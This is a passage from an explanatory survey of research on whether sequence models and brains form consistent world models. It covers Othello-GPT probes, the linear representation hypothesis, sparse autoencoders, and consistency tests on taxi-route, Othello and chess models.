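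Levinson describes the evidence as preliminary. It could reflect beliefs about hidden states, or several related features that happen to fill a triangle. These studies do not establish whether language models form such beliefs about the hidden states of natural text, or whether they update them correctly as they read. Answering either question would require text whose hidden states researchers can label reliably.

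### Separate codes for identical places in mice

Mice also learn to separate places that look the same. In *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (*Nature*, 2025), Sun, Winnubst and colleagues recorded thousands of hippocampal neurons in each of 11 mice over days or weeks. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, contains place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location. Place cells respond to more than location, as Bingman notes in a commentary on the study, *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning* (2025).

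Each mouse ran on a ball in front of screens that showed a virtual corridor. A pattern on the wall near the start indicated whether water would be available at a near or a far point. Everything else looked the same in both versions of the corridor, including long stretches of plain grey wall. To lick only at the right point, a mouse had to remember the pattern after running past it.

At first, the neurons responded similarly to all the grey stretches. By the third session, most mice had distinct patterns of activity for different grey stretches within a corridor. The patterns for the same place in the two versions then separated too, usually just before the far reward point first, and just before the near one later. The mice's licking became more accurate over the same period, but the study doesn't show that this separation caused the improvement.

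In most mice, the codes for the start and the end of the two corridors stayed similar throughout. This fits the rule of grouping histories by the futures they predict. At the end of the corridor, the mouse has already passed both reward points, and its history gives it little information about the next trial. Before the reward points, the same grey wall has a different future depending on the pattern the mouse saw, and the neurons separated these histories.

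Sun and colleagues also lengthened some of the grey stretches for trained mice. When a mouse expected the near reward, the neurons for the stretch before it kept firing until the reward point appeared. When it expected the far reward, the activity switched early to the pattern for the stretch before the far point, then reset when the near point came into view. The activity seems to have followed where the mouse believed it was, and new evidence could correct it. Three of the mice learned to use new wall patterns in about 147 trials, compared with 483 for the original pair, and their neural codes for the rest of the corridor stayed much the same.

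The researchers compared the mice with several artificial systems trained on the same sequences. The closest match was a kind of hidden Markov model that holds many copies of each observation and learns which copy to use from what came before and after. It ended with separate codes for identical-looking places and developed them in the same order as the mice. Some recurrent networks also ended with separate codes but developed them in a different order. Transformers and LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, predicted the next observation accurately, but their activations for identical-looking places remained strongly correlated.

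This is consistent with the experiments in which transformers represent beliefs. Two long lists of activations can be almost the same overall and still differ reliably in a few directions, which is enough for a linear probe or a later layer to tell them apart. Training a network only to predict doesn't require the rest of the activations to differ. When Sun and colleagues added a penalty for correlated activity to an LSTM's loss, the LSTM learned separate codes too.

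## How concepts are stored in a network's activations

Many researchers think networks store most concepts as directions in their activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. It grew out of work on word vectors, the lists of numbers a network learns for each word. In 2013, Mikolov and colleagues noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". Adding a single "male to female" vector to "king" or "man" therefore gives approximately the vector for "queen" or "woman".

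How often such patterns appear depends on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

### Adding a concept and reading it back

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) separates the hypothesis into two claims. A feature is any property of the input, such as whether a text is about cats, and zᵢ is how strongly feature i is present.

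- Linear representation: the activations are a sum of fixed vectors, one per feature, each multiplied by the feature's strength: f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …
- Linear accessibility: for each feature there is a probe vector bᵢ that recovers its strength, so that bᵢ·f ≈ zᵢ.

The vector that a feature adds to a layer's activations can differ from the vector that measures the feature. Suppose a layer has two activations, and "cat" adds (1, 0) to them while "happy" adds (0.6, 0.8). A text about a happy cat then gives (1.6, 0.8). The dot product with the cat vector is 1.6, which is too high because the happy vector points partly in the same direction. The probe (1, −0.75) is orthogonal to the happy vector, so its dot product with the activations is exactly 1. For "happy", the right probe is (0, 1.25).

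Linear accessibility matters because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs. A neuron in the next layer can extract a linearly accessible feature in one step, while any other feature takes more computation.

### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with 512 activations can have at most 512 directions at right angles to each other, and language involves far more concepts than that. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap.

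The smallest example stores three features in two activations, using the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. Each vector is also the probe for its feature.

| Features present | Readings of the three probes |
|---|---|
| the first only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |
| the first and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 |
| none | 0, 0, 0 |

If the next layer sets negative readings to zero, it recovers a single feature perfectly and identifies a pair, with each feature at half strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel, so the input gets the same activations as one with none of them. The network has then wrongly merged the two inputs, and no later layer can separate them. Superposition therefore works only if few features are present at once, which seems plausible for text, since any one passage covers only a few of the possible topics.

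More dimensions reduce the overlap between directions. Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, or 0.04 for 512 dimensions. If at most k features are present at once and the error in each reading must not exceed ε, keeping every overlap below ε/k is enough. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 0.01. Meeting it takes on the order of 10,000 dimensions, multiplied by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of features.

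Garg and colleagues prove that no linear scheme can do much better. For a fixed ε, storing m features with k present at once takes at least about (k²/log k) · log(m/k) neurons, and a number proportional to k² log m is enough. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of neurons, but doubling k roughly quadruples the neurons needed. If the probes didn't have to be linear, about k log(m/k) neurons would be enough. These results limit what a layer could hold, but they don't show that training finds such an arrangement.

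### Othello-GPT

The best-studied case of a concept stored as a direction comes from the board game Othello, in which players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change squares across the board, so a list of moves doesn't directly show which colour is on each square.

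Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of Othello moves. It had eight layers with 512 activations per token, and each of the 60 tokens in its vocabulary stood for a square where a player can move. The training data didn't describe the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. The researchers also trained a copy without the games that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible. Its error rate was 0.02%, so memorised games can't explain the result.

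They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer. The nonlinear probe is a small network with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

Li and colleagues concluded that the network tracked the board but stored it in an essentially nonlinear form. To test whether the network used this representation, they changed the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors (missed legal moves plus illegal predictions), against 2.68 without the edit. The average was even lower, 0.06, on boards that no legal game can reach.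 Those boards can't have appeared in training, so this is strong evidence that the network computes legal moves from its representation of the squares.

Whether the representation looked linear depended on how the probes labeled the discs. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained linear probes on the same network to read whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. At the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. Linear probes for black, white or empty classified no more than 75% correctly.

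The labels make such a difference because a disc's colour depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is. If we write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is, then the colour is the product of the two numbers, with +1 for black and −1 for white. For example, your disc is black if I am playing white, because −1 × −1 = +1. No weighted sum of two such numbers equals their product, so a linear probe can't work out the colour even if the activations contain both facts, but a nonlinear probe can.

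Grouping discs as "mine" and "yours" also suits the network's task better than grouping them as "black" and "white", which the researchers looked for first. If every disc changes colour and the other player is to move, the legal moves stay the same. "Mine" and "yours" describe both positions identically, so the network can apply one set of rules to both.

With the right directions, Nanda and colleagues could edit the network's representation of a square simply by adding a multiple of the square's "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activations at every layer. The network averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's owner and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 with no edit. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped.

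The network's representation of the board doesn't explain all of its behaviour. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board. As the board fills up, an empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a shortcut that doesn't need the whole board may be enough. Editing the represented board still changed the predictions in late positions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, which suggests the network has more than one way of finding a legal move.

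### Finding directions without labels

The Othello researchers knew what to look for and could label every square. For a language model nobody has a complete list of concepts, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that takes one layer's activations x, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths z, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = max(0, W₁x + c₁), x̂ = W₂z + c₂.

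In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ.

The first term rewards an accurate copy, and the second penalises large or numerous feature strengths, so only a few features are active for any input. The columns of W₂ form a dictionary, with each column giving the direction of one feature. Researchers name each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. In a small language model, Huben and colleagues found a feature for words beginning with "w". Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model wrote about the bridge.

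A dictionary's size partly determines how finely it divides concepts. A small dictionary might have a single feature for parcels, while a larger one has separate features for red parcels and blue parcels. This is called feature splitting, and it is harmless as long as users know which level of detail they are looking at.

Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is more troublesome because it makes a feature miss some instances of its concept. Suppose "starts with s" adds a vector of length 1, and the word "short" adds that vector plus a perpendicular one of the same length. Two separate features would each have a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. A single unit-length feature pointing midway between them reconstructs the same activations with a strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the information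 about the first letter. The "starts with s" feature then responds to "snake" and "silver" but not to "short". The language model may represent the first letter of all three words the same way, in which case the split comes from the dictionary and not from the model. Someone using this feature to detect words starting with "s" would miss some of them without knowing why.

Dictionaries also vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. For a large dictionary trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. A dictionary is therefore better understood as one workable description of the activations than as a list of the model's concepts.

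### Circles, spirals and rings

Some concepts don't fit on a single direction. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. A circle needs only two dimensions, and if the seven days are equally spaced around it, adding three days is a rotation by three sevenths of a turn.

A linear probe can still pick out each day. On a circle of radius 1, projecting each day onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and less for the rest, so a threshold of 0.8 isolates Tuesday. But seven separate probes would not reveal that Sunday is next to Monday, which is what makes the arithmetic easy.

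Other shapes fit the hypothesis less well. Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that several language models place numbers on a spiral when they add. A spiral combines a position along a line with a position on a circle, so it can track both a number's size and its last digit. Csordás and colleagues found that small recurrent networks store a token's position in a sequence in the magnitude of the activations rather than their direction, which produces layers of different sizes, like those of an onion. The triangles that represent beliefs about three hidden states are also two-dimensional.

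Lee and colleagues conclude that the strong form of the hypothesis, that networks represent all features as directions, is false. The weak form, that networks represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose testing only claims that name a particular model, layer, feature and set of inputs. Othello-GPT illustrates the need to be this specific, because "mine" passes the test for being a direction and "black" fails it in the same network on the same games.

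The mathematical arguments for linear features apply to a network's last layer, but experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers, and nobody has fully explained the difference. How often two things appear together in the training data may affect whether a network represents their relation linearly. Merullo and colleagues found linear relations between subjects and objects that often occur together, such as countries and their capitals, but not between companies and their chief executives, which occur together less often.

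### Two networks that draw the same skull

A network might compute the same thing in several places even if every concept had its own direction. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". "Fractured" means that separate mechanisms handle what is really one regularity, much like a wrong split inside the network. "Entangled" means that mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another.

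Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces the picture. Plotting one neuron's activation at every pixel produces another picture, so researchers can see everything the neuron does.

One of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing favourites from sets of 15, while an algorithm mutated the networks that drew them and gradually enlarged those networks. One line of descent produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the network that drew it into ordinary layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent to draw the same skull.

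The two networks produce pictures that look identical, but their neurons represent the picture differently. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and some neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes or the mouth. The trained network's neurons show a disordered patchwork, and the left and right sides match only in the final output.

The researchers then changed one weight at a time in small steps. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any of the weights they tried distorted the picture in a meaningless way.

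A simpler case shows how this can happen. Two networks can both compute the V-shaped function |x|:

- k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)], with k = 1;
- k₁ · max(0, x) + k₂ · max(0, −x), with k₁ = k₂ = 1.

The two networks give the same output for every input, but only the first stores the V's symmetry as a single fact. Changing k to 1.1 in the first network makes the whole V steeper, while changing k₁ to 1.1 in the second makes it lopsided.

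Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same fault. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. This could mean that it had separate ways of adding stationery and animals. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake, but the researchers point out that its mechanisms may still be fractured and just cover more cases. We therefore can't tell from behaviour alone whether a large model is fractured, and the researchers don't claim to have shown that one is.

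### Objections and later tests

If networks store concepts as directions, looking at individual neurons may make the network trained to draw a skull seem more disordered than it is, since a suitable rotation of its activations might reveal orderly features. Kumar and colleagues respond that the activations still looked disordered along another set of directions, and that the image still broke apart when they changed many weights together at random.

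The comparison favours the evolved network in other ways too. Picbreeder's visitors kept choosing pictures whose offspring looked interesting, so they indirectly selected for networks that change in meaningful ways. The trained network had only one picture to fit, and its loss did not reward reusing a mechanism. A language model is trained on the same regularities in many contexts, which might push it towards a shared mechanism. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open.

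Later work suggests that gradient descent doesn't always produce fractured networks. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the wiring of a Picbreeder network, replaced most of its weights with random ones, and retrained it. Many of its neurons became symmetrical. They also started from a densely connected network and repeatedly removed neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer. This cut the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left more orderly features. Three standard pruning methods didn't produce such orderly features with the same number of weights. For each picture, the effect was strongest at a particular number of layers.

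Do and colleagues' score is the share of weights that can change slightly while a vision-language model still recognises the object. A weight that does nothing would also count, so the score measures robustness more directly than organisation. They acknowledge that the score is imperfect, though it matched what they saw in the neurons.

People may not be essential either. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a version of Picbreeder in which vision-language models choose the pictures. These models also evolved a skull, and according to Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, the skull changes smoothly when its network is perturbed. Its features were less fractured than those of the trained skull, but they didn't separate neatly into parts such as the mouth and eyes.

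Two further studies, which share authors with the paper that proposed the original hypothesis, test whether well-organised representations have practical benefits. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) trained networks on a changed version of half their inputs, trained them back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. For |x|, they changed the slope for positive x and then checked the outputs for negative x. Well-organised networks forgot much less about the other half. This held only when the change suited their organisation, and even a suitable change could break it if the new slope was too far from the old one.

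In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) tried to produce such organisation during training. They added an autoencoder that learns to compress the main network's activations, and rewarded the main network for being easy to compress. They tested this on division modulo 97, where a small transformer can fit its training examples in under 1,000 steps but take around 79,000 to solve new ones. With the best version of the method, the typical transformer reached 99% accuracy on new examples in about a twelfth as many steps, counting only the transformer's own steps. This is good evidence that a pressure towards regular activations can speed up generalisation on one kind of arithmetic, but the experiment didn't examine whether large language models are fractured.

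### What probes and edits can show

A probe is itself trained, so it may have learned the answer instead of finding it in the network's activations. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe that learns the random labels nearly as well as the real ones is powerful enough to memorise, so its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network. A related check is to probe an untrained network, and Othello-GPT passes it easily. At one layer, the nonlinear probe's error rate was 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one.

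A probe can accurately read information that the network doesn't use. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) trained Othello networks of several sizes. A linear probe could read the board even in single-layer networks, and the smallest network chose legal moves about 95% of the time. But editing the board in a one-layer network had no useful effect on its moves. In an eight-layer network, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, where the probe was still 99.5% accurate. Those two layers probably still carried the board from earlier layers that had already used it.

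If editing the board stored in the activations changes the output as predicted, the network is using that board. A failed edit is harder to interpret. When Li and colleagues changed a square at one layer, the next layer sometimes changed it back, using information that the edit hadn't touched. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer to make the change last.

Steering means adding a concept's direction to a model's activations to push its output towards that concept. A direction that reads a concept perfectly can be the wrong one for steering, because adding it may also change other concepts. In the happy cat example, the probe for "cat" is (1, −0.75). Adding this vector to the activations raises the cat reading by 1.56 but also lowers the happy reading by 0.94, whereas adding (1, 0) would change only the cat reading. With thousands of overlapping features, these side effects are hard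 to predict.

The effect of a steering vector also varies between prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that the same vector worked well on some prompts and barely at all on others, and that for some concepts, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on many prompts. An average over many prompts can hide this variation. Comparing the results with those from random features, as Levinson did when searching for beliefs in Gemma, helps show whether an effect is specific to the concept.

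A successful edit doesn't show that the network normally relies on the edited direction. A large enough push can produce activations that never occur naturally and set off a mechanism that is usually idle. The Othello edits are more convincing than most because they changed one square at a time, and the rules determine exactly which moves are legal after each change. But each edit tested only the next move from one position. Players can reach the same position through different sequences of moves, and the edits don't show whether the network treats those sequences as equivalent.

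## Testing whether a sequence model's implied world is consistent

A model that has learned a game should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves exactly when both sequences lead to the same position. Researchers can check this from the model's predictions, without probing or editing its activations.

### Why legal next moves prove little

A simpler and more common check is to count how often a model's top prediction is legal. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified Connect-4 to show that a model can do very well on this test without representing the board at all. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, even if someone gets four in a row first. A move is illegal only if its column is already full.

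Suppose a model ignores all earlier moves and gives every column a probability of one seventh. With 1,000 rows, a column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so only about 0.7% of possible boards have a full column. The model therefore predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, even though it treats them all as the same state.

Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model's predictions are perfect, meaning that it allows exactly the legal next moves after every history, then it also allows exactly the legal games. Nearly perfect predictions guarantee much less, because two different boards can have the same legal moves for many turns. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, some sequence of moves is legal from one board and not the other, but such sequences may be rare. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest such sequence has four moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves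 don't distinguish the boards.

### Scoring wrong splits and wrong merges

Vafa and colleagues therefore compare whole continuations. They count a model as accepting a continuation if it gives every token in the continuation a probability above a threshold ε, usually 1%.

Their first score, compression precision, catches wrong splits:

1. Pick a state and two different histories that lead to it.
2. Have the model generate 30 continuations of the first history, using only tokens with a probability above ε.
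3. Check whether the model also accepts each of them after the second history. The pair scores 1 if it accepts them all and 0 if it rejects any.
4. Average the scores over many pairs and states.

The other two scores use pairs of histories that lead to different states. Let D be the set of continuations that the rules allow after the first history but not after the second, and let B be the members of D that stop at the first move that makes the difference. Let Dₘ and Bₘ be the same sets according to the model. Then

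distinction recall = |B ∩ Dₘ| / |B| and distinction precision = |Bₘ ∩ D| / |Bₘ|.

In the robot's corridor, "right" leads to the middle and "right, right" leads to the dock. If the robot can only move left or right, B contains two continuations of up to three moves, "right" and "left, right, right". Suppose a model handles the first correctly but accepts the second after both histories, so its recall is ½. Suppose it also accepts "left, left" only from the middle, although it is legal only from the dock. Bₘ then contains "right" and "left, left", but only "right" belongs to B, so precision is also ½.

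Low recall is the usual sign of a wrong merge. Low precision means that the model separates the two histories, but partly by the wrong continuations. The Connect-4 model that ignores the board accepts everything after every history, so its compression is perfect and its recall is 0. A model therefore has to do well on both kinds of test.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these scores to models trained on taxi trips. They represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 street segments, and turned each trip into a sequence with a start, a destination, a compass direction for each step and an end marker. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

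There were three training sets. The first connects the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides from 2014 by the shortest path. The second does the same after adding random traffic delays, so it contains several routes for the same trip. The third consists of random walks through the streets. The networks were ordinary transformers trained on next-token prediction.

| | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
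|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Weights in the model | 89 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Top prediction is a legal turn | almost 100% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Linear probe finds the intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

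The models were good at their task. For pairs of places that had never appeared together in training, the shortest-path model gave the true shortest path 97% of the time. Yet it treated two histories that led to the same state as equivalent in only a tenth of cases. The random-walk model almost never merged different states, but about half the time it wrongly treated the same state as different states. These errors appear only over several steps. A comparison of just the next turn gave the random-walk model a compression score of 100%.

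The researchers also drew the map that each model's routes imply. They kept the real intersections and allowed at most four streets at each, none longer than half a mile. An algorithm followed 6,400 generated routes between random pairs of intersections, adding a false street only when a route couldn't continue on a real one. Even for the random-walk model, the map has streets labelled north-west that head east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers.

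Occasional slips by a model with the right map don't seem to explain the flaws in the map drawn from its routes. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. The map drawn from the model's routes is only a summary of them, and the algorithm failed to fit 1,987 of the 6,400 routes onto it, so the model may not have any single map, right or wrong.

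An inconsistent world model can cause practical problems when a route includes detours. The researchers had each model generate routes turn by turn but sometimes replaced its turn with a random legal one, always leaving a valid way to the destination. The table gives the share of routes that stayed on real streets and reached the destination.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Shortest paths with traffic | Random walks |
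|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| 1% | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The drop at 1% suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make the model fail, whereas someone with a street map could plan again from the new intersection. Shortest-path routes in the training data average about 38 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn affects only about a third of routes, and the share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points.

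### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues ran the same tests on the two Othello networks that Li, Hopkins and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. These scores indicate that it nearly always treats different move orders that reach the same position as equivalent, which the edits to its board representation had not shown.

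The championship network scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27. Both networks produced only legal games when none of their moves were replaced. When the researchers replaced 1% of the moves with random legal ones, only 66% of the championship network's games stayed legal, and at 10%, only 5% did. For the other network, at least 97% of games stayed legal even when half the moves were replaced.

The third test used language models from 2023 and 2024. Three people, A, B and C, sit in three seats, and the model receives statements about who sits where. The state is the set of arrangements that the statements haven't ruled out. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" leave the same single arrangement, so the same further statements should be possible after both.

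GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer, but its compression precision was 0.21 and its distinction recall 0.56. The best compression precision among the eight models was 0.53, for Qwen 1.5 110B, according to the paper's table, although its text says that none exceeded 0.40. The compression test is strict, because the researchers tried five further statements per pair and one inconsistent answer failed the pair. A model that judged each statement consistently 73% of the time, independently of the others, would score about 0.21. The results show that models that solved the puzzles were often inconsistent, but they may not apply to newer models.

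### When unlikely doesn't mean impossible

All these scores treat a low probability as a rejection, which is a mistake for some models. A model trained on shortest paths learns which turns are good rather than which are possible, so it should give a low probability to an existing street that leads away from the destination. The scores then count a legal turn as rejected, and the model can lose recall without having merged any states. The same applies to models trained on championship Othello games, because strong players avoid many legal moves.

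Changing the threshold changes the scores considerably. The figures below come from a smaller sample than the main results, so the values at 0.01 differ slightly.

| ε | Random walks: compression | Random walks: recall | Shortest paths: compression | Shortest paths: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
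| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.70 | 0.29 |

The table supports Vafa and colleagues' conclusion that no threshold makes any of the models coherent, but it also shows that the degree of incoherence depends on the threshold, ε. At ε = 0.0001, the random-walk model passes 79% of compression tests, compared with 50% in the main table, and has almost perfect recall. The evidence against the shortest-path model is stronger, because that model does badly at every threshold and its failure under detours doesn't depend on a threshold.

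Random training data seems to help with both maps and Othello. The comparison on maps is confounded because the random-walk model had 39 times as many training tokens and 17 times as many weights as the shortest-path model. But size can't be the whole explanation, since the model trained on shortest paths with traffic was as large as the random-walk model and had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, yet its compression score was no better than the shortest-path model's. A more likely reason is that random walks reach each intersection in many ways and take every legal turn equally often. The training data then contains many equivalent histories, and the turns missing from it really are impossible.

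### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

A test can avoid the threshold by checking only the move the model would play. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, call a model sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal history. One counterexample proves a model unsound, so they built opponents that search for one.

They trained 24 chess models with 86 million weights each, using six collections of games and four training methods. The models trained on the larger collections looked excellent on ordinary games, with more than 99.7% of their moves legal. Each then played black in 1,000 games that started from ten-move openings in its own training data. White's moves were always legal. The strongest opponent looks one reply ahead. For each legal move a, it finds the highest probability that the model would give to any illegal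 reply, and it plays

the a that maximises max over illegal replies b of P(b | game so far, a).

The table shows how often each opponent caused each of three models trained by ordinary next-token prediction to fail. Some figures for human games are approximate because they are calculated from differences that Balogh and Jelasity report.

| How the opponent picks its legal move | 500,000 random games | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
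|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 95% | 67% | 11% |
| The move the model finds most likely | 42% | 17% | 29% |
| The move the model finds least likely | 95% | 52% | 7% |
| To make a board probe as wrong as possible | 89% | 54% | 6% |
| To make an illegal reply as likely as possible | 99.6% | 97% | 39% |

None of the 24 models was sound. More training games helped, but the strongest opponent still beat the model trained on 10 million random games almost every time.

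These figures differ from the 99.7% partly because worst-case failure differs from typical failure. On new games of the kind it had trained on, the model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move 0.14% of the time. If these errors were independent, about 7% of games with 50 replies would contain one. An opponent that can read the model's probabilities raises that share to 97%, so errors must be much more likely in some positions, and legal play can reach those positions from almost any opening. This may not matter to someone who wants a program that usually plays legal chess, but it should matter to anyone who wants to rely on the model in unfamiliar positions or against people trying to break it.

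Balogh and Jelasity's failure rates also combine illegal moves with cases where the model wrongly predicts that the game is over. Of the 97% above, only 44.5 percentage points came from illegal moves. In the collection of human games, 70% end early, for instance because a player resigns, so predicting an early end may be correct about what people do. When that model faced the moves it rated most likely, it failed in 29% of games but played an illegal move in only 3%.

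Many models also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest training game. The rules of chess don't change at move 150, so this is a clear case of a wrong split. Some of the failures therefore have more to do with the length of the game than with the position on the board.

The chess results seem to contradict the lesson about random data, because the model trained on human games was the hardest to defeat. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it was steering play back towards familiar positions, so they tested it from random legal openings. The strongest opponent's success rate rose from 39% to 67% after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60. The model's apparent soundness therefore depended largely on familiar openings. However, 86% is still below the 97% for the model trained on random games, so this experiment does not support the idea that random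 data makes a chess model more consistent.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained models to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves, so that the training directly showed which moves were possible. Trained on 10 million random games, such a model lasted an average of 81 moves after the opening against the strongest opponent, compared with 52 for the ordinary model, but it still failed in 99% of games.

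### Boards that a probe can read but the model may not use

The opponent that attacks the board probe relies on the assumption that a model whose internal board is wrong will play an illegal move. It did worse than random play against all 12 models trained on random games. Balogh and Jelasity looked for the reason in the last layer, where the probe reads the board and the network computes its next move.

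They calculated how the activations would have to change to improve the probe's board, and how they would have to change to improve the predicted move. The two directions were almost at right angles, as unrelated directions usually are in 768 dimensions. When this opponent forced the ordinary model trained on 10 million random games into an illegal move, the move was legal on the probe's board in only 14% of cases. The model therefore usually played the illegal move even though the probe's board contained enough information to rule it out.

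Training the network and the probe together didn't help either. With 10 million random games, the probe's accuracy rose from 96% to almost 100%, but the strongest opponent's success rate stayed at about 97%. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of the models, the boards they extracted have no causal role in next-token prediction.

That conclusion may hold only for the last layer. The chess models could use a representation of the board in earlier layers and merely carry a copy of it to the end, as Hazineh and colleagues' eight-layer Othello network probably does. Comparing directions can't rule this out because it isn't an intervention.

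### Training on more than the next token

If next-token prediction does too little to make a network merge equivalent histories, a different loss might do more. In multi-token prediction, extra output layers use the same activations to predict tokens two or more steps ahead, and developers can discard those layers after training. Two histories that lead to the same place often have the same later tokens, so the extra loss tends to make their activations more similar.

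Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, point out that this pull can be too strong. They trained a very simple network on two paths, A → C → E and B → D → E. Training it to predict two steps ahead also strengthened the link from A to D, a step that never occurred in the data, because D leads to E just as C does. In larger random graphs, training transformers to predict four tokens instead of one lowered the probability they gave to legal steps from 99.5% to 98.5% in the cases tested.

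Their remedy adds two terms to the loss. The main one pulls each prediction of a later step towards the activations that the network computes once it has read the true steps in between. The second pulls it towards the network's own vector for the correct token. They tested both kinds of training on the shortest-path taxi data:

| Training | Similarity of activations for the same state | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with 1% detours |
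|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 0.69 | 0.108 | 0.357 | 0.210 | 69% |
| Eight tokens | 0.82 | 0.114 | 0.293 | 0.182 | 72% |
| Eight tokens and the added terms | 0.85 | 0.143 | 0.285 | 0.201 | 73% |

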